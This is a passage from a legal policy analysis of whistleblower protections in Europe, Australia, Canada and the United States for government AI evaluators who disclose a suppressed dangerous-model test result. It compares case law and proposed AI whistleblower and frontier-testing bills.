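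The 2023 *Halet* judgment widened public interest to cover lawful but reprehensible conduct, and even information that only contributes to an important public debate. The court gives most weight to revealing illegal acts and least to contributing to a debate. It also told judges to weigh all the harm a disclosure does, including harm to customers and the public as well as the employer. Yurttagül (2024) noted that *Halet* was the first of these cases to involve a fully private employer, which makes it useful to contractors' staff.

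Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argued that the court still fell short. Judges balance the test's criteria only after a disclosure, so two careful lawyers could advise the same evaluator differently on whether to speak.

### The six criteria applied to the test case

Suppose that the evaluator works for a European government and goes to the press after managers close the file. The six criteria, in the order *Halet* used, would apply as follows:

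1. **Other channels.** The court prefers an internal report first, but does not insist on it if the report would be pointless. The evaluator has made one and received no reasons. A government would point to any outside body that the evaluator could have tried, such as Britain's Civil Service Commission. The evaluator could answer that none of them was likely to act before the release.
2. **Authenticity.** Whistleblowers must check their information as carefully as they reasonably can, but may turn out to be wrong. An evaluator who ran the test is in a good position here, provided that the warning is open about the test's limits.
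3. **Good faith.** The court asks whether the person acted for money, out of a grudge or to gain some other advantage. Nothing in the test case suggests this. A dispute with the managers over promotion would give the government something to argue about.
4. **Public interest.** A model that helps novices with a dangerous biological task easily qualifies. The developer's contrary statement strengthens the case, particularly if it broke the law. Version (d) is stronger still, since it shows officials falsifying a safety result.
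5. **Harm.** Version (a) does little harm because it omits the protocol, though it could damage the developer's launch and the agency's relations with other developers. Version (b) adds the loss of company secrets. In version (c) the government can also claim harm to national security, and Strasbourg judges usually give governments considerable latitude on that subject.
6. **Severity of the punishment.** Dismissal and prosecution count heavily against a government because they deter other people from speaking. In Halet's case, as ETUC's *Halet v Luxembourg (no. 21884/18)* summarises it, the court stressed the combined deterrent effect of his dismissal and conviction. A written reprimand for the same disclosure might survive.

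The evaluator would probably win in version (a) or (d). The outcome in version (b) would depend on whether the warning would have been credible without the developer's files. Version (c) would probably fail unless the classification was plainly unjustified, though under *Bucur* a court cannot reject the claim merely because the document was marked secret.

### Who can go to Strasbourg

The court hears complaints against the 46 states that are party to the Convention, and the EU is not one of them. After losing in the EU's courts, Connolly complained to Strasbourg against all 15 countries that were then EU members. The court rejected the case in 2008 because EU bodies had handled the whole dispute and none of those states had done anything to him. An AI Office official dismissed by the Commission would almost certainly face the same result.

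That official could still cite *Guja* and *Halet* in the EU's General Court. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and requires judges to protect it at least as much as the Convention does. But EU judges would be deciding whether to set aside a dismissal by an EU institution, and no court outside the EU could review their decision.

If Belgium prosecuted the official, it would be answerable to the Strasbourg court for its own acts, as it was in *Tillack v. Belgium* (2007). Hans-Martin Tillack, a German journalist in Brussels, had used confidential OLAF documents in 2002 to report on allegations from a later disclosure by van Buitenen. OLAF complained to the Belgian authorities, who searched his home and office in 2004 to find his source. The court held that the searches had violated his rights, and he won because Belgian police, not OLAF, had carried them out.

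Evaluators at UK AISI and at national agencies in EU countries can take a case to the European Court of Human Rights once they have exhausted the remedies at home. British courts also apply the Convention themselves. A national expert on loan to the AI Office could complain to the court about punishment by the home government, but not about the Commission ending the loan. Under *Bucur*, even a GCHQ secondee, whom British whistleblower law excludes, could bring a claim. An American evaluator dismissed by CAISI could not, because the United States is not a party to the Convention.

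The Strasbourg court is also slow. Bucur waited for a judgment for more than 16 years after his press conference. The court can find a breach and award money, but it does not usually order reinstatement.

### The test case in the EU

The table shows the probability that an ordinary AI Office official would be protected from dismissal. It assumes the official has reported the finding internally, has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act, and has respected any waiting period under Article 22b.

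| Audience | (a) Summary | (b) With company secrets | (c) Classified | (d) Evidence of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or Secretary-General | Strong protection | Strong protection | Strong protection if cleared to see it | Strong protection |
| OLAF | Probably protected | Probably protected | Only by a secure route | Strong protection |
| European Ombudsman or president of another EU institution | Probably protected | Probably protected | Only by a secure route | Strong protection |
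| Individual member of the European Parliament | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected | Unprotected | Uncertain, worse than even |
| National or foreign regulator | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected | Unprotected | Uncertain, worse than even |
| Press and public | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected | Unprotected | Uncertain, worse than even |

An evaluator at a national agency in an EU country has a better chance of being protected for going to the press. If the evaluator has good grounds to believe that the developer is breaking the AI Act, or is about to, the Directive's exception for imminent danger would probably protect version (a), and could protect version (b) if the warning needed the company's material. Protection for version (d) is less certain, because an agency that alters its own report may not have broken any EU law the Directive covers. The evaluator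 would then have to rely on national law and *Guja*.

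## David McBride, Richard Boyle and the laws of Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada are outside the European Convention, so their evaluators depend on national law. Both countries let public servants warn the public about an urgent danger, and Canada's secrecy law has a public-interest defence, which Britain and the United States lack. But Australia prosecuted David McBride and Richard Boyle, two officials who had gone to the press, although both claimed immunity under its whistleblower statute, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013. McBride went to prison, and Boyle faced charges for more than six years.

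### McBride's secret files

McBride was an army lawyer who served twice in Afghanistan. He came to believe that commanders, for the sake of appearances, were letting military police investigate special forces soldiers for murder without grounds for suspicion. According to the ACT Supreme Court's *R v McBride (No 4)* (2024), he complained in May 2014 to the federal police, who saw no evidence of a crime, and to the defence force's inspector-general. The inspector-general, whose inquiry ended in August 2015, could not substantiate many of McBride's complaints but agreed that some of the military police's warrants were invalid.

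Meanwhile McBride was printing documents after work and carrying them home in a backpack. He took 235, 207 of them marked secret. While the inquiry was still running, he gave copies to two journalists, who published nothing. In 2016 he gave a larger set to Daniel Oakes of the ABC, the public broadcaster. Oakes drew the opposite conclusion from McBride's and told him the story would say special forces killed people unnecessarily. McBride replied, by his own account, "Never call me again." The ABC published *The Afghan Files* in July 2017. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Dark day for democracy as military whistleblower David McBride imprisoned* points out that an official inquiry later confirmed the ABC's reporting. The sentencing judge gave McBride no credit for this, because the military had begun that inquiry before it knew of his leaks.

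McBride claimed immunity under the 2013 Act, but no court decided whether it protected him. In 2014, one of the inspector-general's investigators had explained how to turn his complaint into a disclosure under the Act, but he had declined. When the immunity hearing opened in October 2022, the government claimed secrecy over parts of his evidence on national security grounds, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *McBride prosecution proceeding to trial after government intervention undermines whistleblowing defence* called a "last-minute" claim. Neither side may use evidence withheld this way. As The Conversation's *David McBride is facing jailtime for helping reveal alleged war crimes* explains, McBride then had difficulty showing that the files revealed wrongdoing, that he had tried to report it, and that he had disclosed no more than necessary, and he dropped his immunity claim.

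Secrecy instead hurt the prosecution in Thomas Drake's case, where American prosecutors dropped their main charges to avoid revealing secrets. An evaluator with a classified finding can't predict which side secrecy will hurt. But a defendant who has to prove an immunity is at a disadvantage, because the government usually controls the evidence.

McBride next relied on the wording of section 73A of the Defence Act, which forbids people to pass on military information outside their "official duty". He argued that his oath gave him a duty to act in the public interest. The trial judge, David Mossop, disagreed. The chief justice who heard McBride's request to appeal called the argument "an ambitious one", according to AAP's *War crime whistleblower loses appeal, flags guilty plea*. In November 2023 McBride pleaded guilty to theft and two counts under section 73A. Mossop sentenced him to five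 years and eight months, with at least 27 months in prison.

The territory's Court of Appeal upheld McBride's conviction and sentence in May 2025. It agreed that an officer's duty is to follow lawful orders, as summarised in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *McBride Heads to the High Court*. The High Court of Australia refused him a further appeal that October in a one-page ruling, *McBride v The King* (2025). He left prison on parole on 13 August 2026, the day his minimum term ended, according to The New Daily's *Whistleblower David McBride walks free from prison* (2026).

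Mossop noted in his judgment that section 73A applies to civilian public servants as well as soldiers and sets no maximum prison term. An evaluator who tested a model for the Defence Department could therefore be charged under it. Mossop also accepted that deterrence may count for less in sentencing if a disclosure served the public interest or if the lawful channels were inadequate. McBride's lawyers did not try to prove either. The evaluator in the test case, whose managers closed the file without giving reasons, would have more to argue on both points.

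### Boyle's evidence

Boyle collected debts for the Australian Taxation Office. In 2017 he complained internally that the office was overusing notices that let it take money straight from taxpayers' bank accounts, according to Karmactive's *Boyle Whistleblower Case*. The office rejected the complaint, and in 2018 he went on the ABC's *Four Corners*. His allegations led to reforms at the office, according to InDaily Queensland's *Calls for reforms after ATO whistleblower’s years-long ordeal* (2025). Prosecutors nevertheless charged him with 66 offences, which they later cut to 24.

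The charges concerned how Boyle had built his case, for example by copying taxpayers' details and secretly recording conversations. A judge rejected his immunity claim in 2023, and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2024. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *No Criminal Conviction for ATO Whistleblower Richard Boyle* reports that the appeal court found the immunity did not cover these preparatory acts, which it treated separately from his approach to the press. The Act protects a person for *making* a disclosure, not for collecting the material for it.

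In May 2025 Boyle pleaded guilty to four charges: disclosing protected information, making a record of it, recording another person's tax file number, and using a listening device to record a private conversation. That August, Judge Liesl Kudelka recorded no conviction and released him on a 12-month good behaviour bond of $500. "Blowing the whistle can be a tough gig," she told him, according to The Qldr's *‘Tough gig’: tax office whistleblower spared jail* (2025). Boyle described himself as "broken, physically, mentally and financially".

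The ruling has some logic if the agency investigates honestly, because a public servant needs only reasonable grounds to make a disclosure and the agency is supposed to gather the proof. If the agency investigates badly, the employee has no evidence to show the next person they tell. In version (d), for example, managers could delete the earlier draft. But an Australian evaluator who photographs both drafts, or records the manager who changed the figure, may commit a crime that the later disclosure does not excuse. As in the United States, reporting where the drafts are stored is safer.

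### What the Australian Act allows

The Public Interest Disclosure Act does more than the American whistleblower statute, which mainly restrains employers. A disclosure that meets its conditions carries immunity from prosecution, lawsuits and workplace discipline alike. It has three main routes:

- An internal disclosure goes to a supervisor or an authorised officer of the agency, or in suitable cases to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. The official needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information tends to show wrongdoing of a listed kind. The agency normally has 90 days to investigate.
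- An external disclosure can go to anyone except a foreign public official. The person must already have disclosed the same information internally, and the investigation must have run out of time or have been inadequate, or the agency's response must have been. The disclosure must reveal no more than is reasonably necessary, and it must not, on balance, be contrary to the public interest.
- An emergency disclosure can go to the same people. The official must reasonably believe that the information concerns a "substantial and imminent danger" to health, safety or the environment, and may reveal only enough to alert the recipient. Exceptional circumstances must justify skipping the internal report or not waiting for its result.

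The external and emergency routes both exclude "intelligence information", which covers anything that came from an Australian intelligence agency, however harmless. An external disclosure also cannot be about an intelligence agency's conduct. A secret marking does not by itself exclude a document, but courts give it heavy weight when assessing the public interest. Version (c) therefore has a slim chance in Australia if the industry department classified the finding, and none if the finding came from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's equivalent of the NSA.

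An agency, an official or a government contractor must have committed the listed wrongdoing, so a dangerous private product is not enough. The list otherwise fits the test case well. It includes conduct that unreasonably increases a risk to someone's health or safety, and it expressly includes falsifying the results of scientific research, which is the allegation in version (d).

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

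An earlier round of changes had focused the scheme on what the Attorney-General's Department called "integrity-related wrongdoing". In 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, published a draft of a second round. According to the Law Council of Australia's *Public Sector Whistleblower Reforms* (2025), the draft would create a Whistleblower Ombudsman inside the existing Ombudsman's office and restructure much of the 2013 Act. In *Consultation on stage two public sector whistleblower reforms*, Rowland promised to introduce the package by the end of that year. An evaluator should check which version of the Act is in force before relying on it.

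In Human Rights Watch's *Joint Civil Society Submission* (2025), civil society groups supported reform but wrote that the draft fell short. The Attorney-General's Department's *Public sector whistleblower reforms* page lists a "no wrong doors" approach as one theme of the consultation. Under this approach, people would not lose protection by reporting to the wrong office. McBride might have benefited, because the inspector-general he chose in 2014 could not receive disclosures under the Act. Boyle would not have benefited unless Parliament had also extended the immunity to gathering evidence.

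A rival bill, the Parliament of Australia's *Whistleblower Protection Authority Bill 2025* (2025), would go further by setting up a separate authority to investigate the mistreatment of whistleblowers and take enforcement action. It lapsed at the end of a parliament in July 2025, and the Senate restored it to the agenda two days later.

A 2026 government bill would repeal or remove criminal penalties from more than 300 secrecy provisions, over a third of the federal total, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Bill introduced to reduce over a third of Commonwealth secrecy provisions*. But it would also create an offence for people with confidentiality obligations. Every evaluator has such obligations, so having fewer provisions may not reduce an evaluator's own risk.

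### The test case in Australia

The Australian AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government announced it in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026. Its staff are public servants, so both the 2013 Act and the secrecy offences apply to them. The Act also covers contractors' employees, who can use the same routes to the press.

The evaluator's original report to the managers may not count as an internal disclosure, because it described a company's model and did not accuse any official of wrongdoing. A second report, about the decision to close the file, would be much more likely to count. But a 90-day investigation would end long after the release, so the evaluator would need the emergency route. The release date is a strong reason not to wait for the investigation to finish. Whether the danger is "imminent" is less clear and, as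 in Britain, depends on whether the release itself creates the danger or only a later attack would.

The table assumes that the evaluator has made that second report and gathered no evidence unlawfully.

| Audience | (a) Summary | (b) With company secrets | (c) Classified | (d) Evidence of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor or authorised officer | Probably protected | Probably protected | Probably protected if cleared to see it | Strong protection |
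| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Probably protected | Probably protected | Only by a secure route | Strong protection |
| MP, Australian regulator or press | Uncertain | Uncertain, worse than even | Probably unprotected; unprotected if from an intelligence agency | Probably protected if the investigation fails; uncertain before then |
| Foreign regulator | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |

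The last row means that an Australian evaluator might lawfully warn a London newspaper about a model but, oddly, could not rely on the Act to warn UK AISI.

### Canada's emergency rule

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute opened in November 2024. It is abbreviated CAISI, as the American unit was before it was last renamed, but the two are separate. The Canadian institute is part of the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Some of its research takes place at the National Research Council, a government body, and some through CIFAR, a research charity.

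The Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act covers the staff of the department and the Council. It lets them report wrongdoing to a supervisor, a designated senior officer or the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, an independent investigator. Wrongdoing includes an act or omission that creates "a substantial and specific danger" to life, health or safety, but it must occur in or relate to the public sector. Researchers funded by CIFAR are not public servants. The Act forbids their employers to punish them for giving the Commissioner information about public-sector wrongdoing, but it does not protect them if they go to the press.

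Section 16 allows a public servant to tell the public instead, on these conditions:

- There is not enough time to make the disclosure through the ordinary channels.
- The public servant reasonably believes that the act or omission is a serious offence, or that it poses an imminent risk of a substantial and specific danger to people or the environment.
- No restriction "created by or under any Act of Parliament" applies to the information.

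The time condition is a problem in the test case. An email to the Commissioner takes minutes, so an evaluator with three weeks left has time to make an internal disclosure, but not enough time for anyone to act on it. The evaluator could argue that Parliament must have meant to include time for action, since otherwise the rule would help only people with a few minutes to spare. That is a sensible reading, but the wording favours the government. Section 16 also has no equivalent of Australia's external route for someone whose managers have already heard the warning and ignored it.

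The condition about restrictions is stricter than American law, under which a regulation could not remove Robert MacLean's protection. Canada's phrase "by or under" an Act covers regulations as well as statutes. A department might argue that the phrase also covers confidentiality rules in a code of conduct, because the whistleblower Act requires such codes. If a court agreed, almost nothing an evaluator knows could qualify. Version (b) probably fails the condition anyway, because the Access to Information Act generally requires agencies to withhold companies' confidential information.

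No published decision appears to have upheld a public warning under section 16. A public servant who suffers reprisals must complain to the Commissioner, usually within 60 days. Only the Commissioner can send the case to the tribunal that orders remedies, and that tribunal has heard very few cases.

An older rule made by judges has a better record of protecting public servants who speak out. In *Fraser v. Public Service Staff Relations Board* (1985), Canada's Supreme Court held that public servants owe the government loyalty but may criticize it publicly if it breaks the law or if its policies endanger life, health or safety. Health Canada reprimanded two of its scientists, Margaret Haydon and Shiv Chopra, for saying on television in 1998 that managers were pressing them to approve veterinary drugs of doubtful safety. In *Haydon v. Canada* (2000), the Federal Court set the reprimands aside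 because drug safety was a legitimate public concern and the scientists had tried to resolve the matter internally.

Haydon's position was close to an evaluator's, since she judged companies' products for the government. But she complained of pressure on reviewers rather than publishing a confidential test result. The protection also did not last. The courts upheld a later suspension for her comments to a newspaper about a ban on Brazilian beef, and Health Canada dismissed both scientists for insubordination in 2004.

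### Canada's public-interest defence

Canada's main secrecy statute, renamed the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act in 2024, has special offences for people "permanently bound to secrecy". These people include current and former staff of the main intelligence agencies, and others who have received a personal notice. They can get up to 14 years in prison for disclosing "special operational information", such as the identity of a secret source or a method of collecting intelligence.

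The defence applies only to these offences, and the defendant has to prove it. A court takes the conditions in order:

1. The defendant acted to reveal a crime that they reasonably believed someone had committed, or was about to commit, while working for the Canadian government.
2. Before going public, the defendant took the concern and all the relevant information to the head of their organisation or the deputy attorney general. If no answer came within a reasonable time, they took it to the independent agency that reviews intelligence work and waited again. A defendant may skip this step if the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm.
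3. The public interest in disclosure outweighed the public interest in secrecy. The court considers the seriousness of the crime, the harm the disclosure risked, and whether the defendant revealed more than was necessary.

No defendant appears to have won with this defence. Few cases under the statute go to trial. In the best-known one, Cameron Ortis, a senior police intelligence official, did not use the defence but told the jury that he had authority to send secret material to the targets of investigations. The jury convicted him in 2023.

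The defence would rarely help an evaluator. A dangerous commercial model is not a crime by a Canadian official, so version (c) fails the first condition, even if the warning could save lives. Version (d) might meet that condition if falsifying the report amounted to a criminal breach of trust. Even then, the evaluator would have to be permanently bound to secrecy, such as a cyber specialist on loan from the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency.

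An ordinary institute employee who leaked a classified finding would face a different offence under section 4 of the same statute, to which the defence does not apply. An Ontario judge struck down parts of section 4 in 2006 as too vague and too broad, after police used it to search a journalist's home. That ruling gives the evaluator a constitutional argument against a section 4 charge, but not a right to disclose, and prosecutors could still charge breach of trust.

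### The test case in Canada

The table covers an ordinary public servant at the Canadian institute who has already told managers about the finding and the closing of the file. It takes account of both the *Fraser* rule and section 16.

| Audience | (a) Summary | (b) With company secrets | (c) Classified | (d) Evidence of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor or senior officer | Probably protected | Probably protected | Probably protected if cleared to see it | Strong protection |
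| Integrity Commissioner | Probably protected | Probably protected | Only by a secure route | Strong protection |
| Parliamentary committee, in formal evidence | Probably protected | Probably protected | Only if the committee can hear it securely | Strong protection |
| Foreign regulator | Probably unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Probably unprotected |
| Press and public | Uncertain, worse than even | Probably unprotected | Unprotected | Uncertain |

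A parliamentary committee is the best audience outside the government, because the Act protects honest disclosures made in parliamentary proceedings whether or not time had run out. Emailing a member wouldn't give the evaluator the same protection, so the committee would need to call them as a witness before the release.

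## Proposed reforms, tested against the cases

Senators introduced an AI whistleblower bill in May 2025, and members of both houses proposed several bills on testing frontier models in 2026. The whistleblower bill would help employees of AI companies a lot, but it would do almost nothing for a civil servant at CAISI. Other reforms could help government evaluators more, but most appear to have no sponsor yet. Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

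### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Chuck Grassley. The House version is H.R.3460. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

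The bill would forbid employers to punish anyone for reporting an "AI violation". The term covers breaches of federal law connected with AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that one of these problems exists. They may report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to deal with it.

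A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive them.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) defends the bill with an example that resembles the test case but involves an employee of the developer. A company's own evaluation shows that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get round, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. The company may have broken no law, so an employee who told an agency in confidence might have no protection today.

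A broad whistleblower law could also let disgruntled staff pass technical secrets to competitors. Bullock and Arnold reply that this bill protects only reports made inside the company or to government officials. The bill would therefore not protect a warning to the media or a watchdog group.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

In July 2026 two non-profit groups, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), published proposed amendments to the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes that Congress delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger. It argues that the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and would take years of litigation to interpret. With the phrase in place, a worker would have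 to show an inadequate response as well as a danger, and a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

Teresa Chambers's case suggests they are right to worry. She won protection for saying that a dangerous road often had two officers instead of four. Under the bill's wording, her department could have answered that it was reviewing its staffing, and the court would have had to decide whether a review was an appropriate response.

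But the extra burden is lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the worker would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. A file closed without reasons, as in the test case, would support that belief. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* proposes adding breaches of a company's own safety protocols to the definition, which would give courts a clearer standard than the word "appropriately".

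### Whether an agency is an "employer"

CAISSI is almost certainly not an employer under the bill, which defines an employer as any "person" engaged in commerce who pays someone for work. The definition lists companies, partnerships and contractors, among others, but not government agencies. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court presumed that "person" in a federal statute excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. Courts also require Congress to waive the government's immunity clearly before anyone can sue it for money. The evaluator could not sue the manager instead, because the manager does not pay the evaluator's salary.

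The bill would not have helped MacLean, Chambers, Graham or the FDA's device reviewers, because they all worked for federal agencies. It would help people who test models for the government but work for someone else. The contractor that runs Los Alamos fits the bill's definition of an employer, and a scientist there could report a developer's AI violation because the violation does not have to be the employer's own. The bill would also protect a scientist who tells only a project leader with supervisory authority, which the existing contractor law may not do.

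Employees of intelligence agency contractors could gain even more, since no court enforces their current protection. The bill makes no exception for intelligence work, so as written it could let them take their case to a jury if the original disclosure was lawful.

### Outside testers and public warnings

Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They have in mind researchers at independent testing organisations, whom a developer does not employ but can cut off if it dislikes what they find. Congress widened a whistleblower law in this way in 2010, when it extended the protection for people who report fraud at public companies to employees of those companies' subsidiaries. The Labor Department had dismissed many complaints because the worker's direct employer was a private subsidiary.

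A CAISSI evaluator also gets access under a written agreement, so the amendment might stop a developer from demanding that the agency remove a particular evaluator from work on its models. It would not stop the agency from dismissing the evaluator unless Congress also named federal agencies as employers.

Another of their amendments would protect public disclosure in three situations: the worker has already reported the problem and nobody has acted within a reasonable time; the worker reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious; or the worker reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. It would never protect the disclosure of classified information.

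Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the United States. It would be new for most private workers, but the Whistleblower Protection Act already lets federal civil servants go to the press, as MacLean did. The change would matter most to a Los Alamos scientist with version (a), the unclassified summary. That scientist now has no protection for telling a reporter, but would probably have it under the amendment if an internal report had failed. Staff could use the rule on imminent danger to skip official channels whenever a release date was near, though the requirement of a reasonable belief would exclude the weakest claims. The amendment would be safer if it also required, as Australian law does, that the worker reveal no more than necessary.

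### The 2026 bills on frontier models

Four proposals from 2026 would change how frontier models are tested. The first was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. Its sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Stage in early December 2026 | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Discussion draft from June | Includes a voluntary federal programme |
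| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte and Trahan; only Trahan on the revised version | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | New Senate bill | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Discussion draft from 2 December | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The Great American AI Act also has whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues criticise both it and Grassley's bill for protecting only people whom a company pays. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the other three bills on testing, licensing and liability, but do not discuss whistleblower clauses or the publication of results. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the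 SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "increased transparency from frontier labs", which is different from transparency about the government's own tests.

Even without a whistleblower clause, the SAFE AI Act could strengthen an evaluator's position under existing law. Hashim and colleagues report that government staff would test models before a company deployed them, even internally, and that the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. An evaluator's finding would then bear on a decision the government had to make, much as Cathy Covington's memos concerned timber permits that her agency had to approve. That would largely solve the private-company problem from the *Aviles* and *McCarthy* cases. The evaluator could also more easily prove that suppressing a result had caused a danger, because the government could have stopped the release.

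An agency with the power to approve models would also have its own decisions to defend. At the FDA, the director of the office that had approved Vioxx was among those who wanted David Graham to change his conclusions. Evaluators working inside a company would also see its confidential files every day, so more of their findings would resemble version (b), and disclosing them would risk prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act. Congress could reduce that risk with one sentence authorising evaluators to give such material to congressional committees and named regulators.

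The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would instead give the testing to private organisations. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover their staff, and the contractor law would cover them only if the organisation held a federal contract or grant. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Grassley's bill would protect those auditors' staff from their employers, so the bill becomes more important as private testing grows.

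The Great American AI Act could also close a disclosure route that evaluators have now. Its draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If that suspended California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, evaluators would lose one of the clearest violations they can report under the federal immunity for disclosing company secrets. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override made it harmful overall. None of the three later bills would override stronger state laws.

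Even groups that want strict rules have not made whistleblower protection a priority. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations treated binding standards and independent evaluations as the minimum, and mentioned whistleblowers only among other measures that deserve attention.

### Enforcement for reclassified staff

Civil servants whom the president moves into Schedule Policy/Career must take retaliation complaints to their own agency's lawyers. Congress could restore their right to bring whistleblower claims to the Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board without changing the category's other rules. The Saving the Civil Service Act, introduced in 2025, would go further by restricting such transfers across the civil service. Nobody appears to have proposed the narrower change specifically for AI evaluators.

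Reclassified staff can no longer have the board make the final decision on whether the law protects their disclosures. If Covington had been in the new category, her agency's lawyers would have made that decision about her memos.

The narrower change would block only dismissals for protected disclosures, so presidents could still remove officials who obstruct their policies, which is the category's stated purpose. A more serious problem is that the president can now dismiss the Special Counsel and the board's members at will. Congress could avoid this problem by letting reclassified staff sue in federal court, as contractors' employees eventually can.

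### A deadline for publishing results

A law could require CAISSI to publish a redacted summary of each test by the day the developer releases the model. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Budd asked for publication but did not propose a duty to publish or a deadline. S.2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would require a plan that summarises the outcomes of government testing, but that summary could easily describe trends and leave out the result for a named model. No bill seems to require each result to be published by a deadline.

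The FDA already works under a similar rule, which Congress passed in 2007, after Vioxx. When the agency approves an entirely new drug, it must publish a summary of its reviewers' conclusions within 48 hours, or later if the summary needs redaction. The summary must record disagreements within the review team. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final.

A rule like this would change the test case more than any whistleblower law, because the evaluator might have nothing left to disclose. It would forbid the edit in version (d) if the earlier draft was final. It would also have made the reported halt of June 2026 unlawful for any results the rule covered, because a White House official cannot suspend a statute by instruction.

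Managers could evade the duty by classifying a result or never finishing the report. Congress could make that harder by requiring a public list of every released model that CAISI has tested, with a reason for each missing summary. CAISI could still give a vague reason, but a congressional committee would know which file to request.

### Clauses in testing agreements

CAISI and UK AISI could change their agreements with developers without new legislation. A useful clause would state that the agency's own results do not belong to the developer, and that the developer will not ask the agency to remove or investigate anyone for a protected disclosure. Nobody appears to have formally proposed such a clause for government testing. In the nearest proposal, Gitau and colleagues would forbid AI companies to impose agreements that discourage reporting. They borrow this from the Securities and Exchange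 Commission's Rule 21F-17, which a company can break by imposing such an agreement, even if the agreement never silences anyone.

The clause might have helped the FDA's device reviewers, whose managers began monitoring a reviewer's computer within days of a complaint from GE's lawyers. Under it, such complaints could have gone to the inspector general instead of the managers the reviewers had accused. But an agreement cannot override the Trade Secrets Act, so developers would keep their remedy against anyone who leaked real secrets. If some still refused to sign, the agency would at least learn before testing began that they expected to control the results.

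### Classified findings

A CAISSI civil servant has no secure and clearly protected way to take a finding to Congress if the NSA has classified it. Congress could let any federal evaluator bring a classified AI danger to the intelligence committees, whichever agency classified it, which appears to be a new idea for AI. The provision in the Senate's intelligence bill would let employees go ahead after seven days without instructions, but it would help only people who can already use the urgent-concern procedure.

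The seven-day rule would have shortened the delay in the 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard. It would have done little for Thomas Drake, who had already spoken to congressional investigators. In 1998 the Justice Department raised the traditional constitutional objection, that Congress could not let employees hand over secrets without the president's permission, and Congress settled for the procedure through inspectors general. A new route could limit that conflict by sending evaluators only to committees that already receive intelligence secrets, in rooms built for handling them.

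A public-interest defence would help an evaluator prosecuted for going to the press. Representative Rashida Tlaib has proposed one for the Espionage Act, and the Law Commission recommended one for Britain, but neither proposal is specific to AI. The defence would have given Reality Winner an argument to put to a jury. It would probably not have saved David Shayler, who went to a newspaper before trying any official route. McBride's case shows a practical weakness, which is that the government may be able to withhold the evidence a defendant needs to prove the defence.

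Opponents of the defence say that one employee cannot judge what a leak will damage, and that a jury decides too late to prevent the damage. Legislators could answer the first objection by requiring employees to report internally beforehand and disclose only what the public needs. They cannot fully answer the second, so a secure route to Congress should come first, with the defence reserved for cases in which that route has failed.

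### An expert alert

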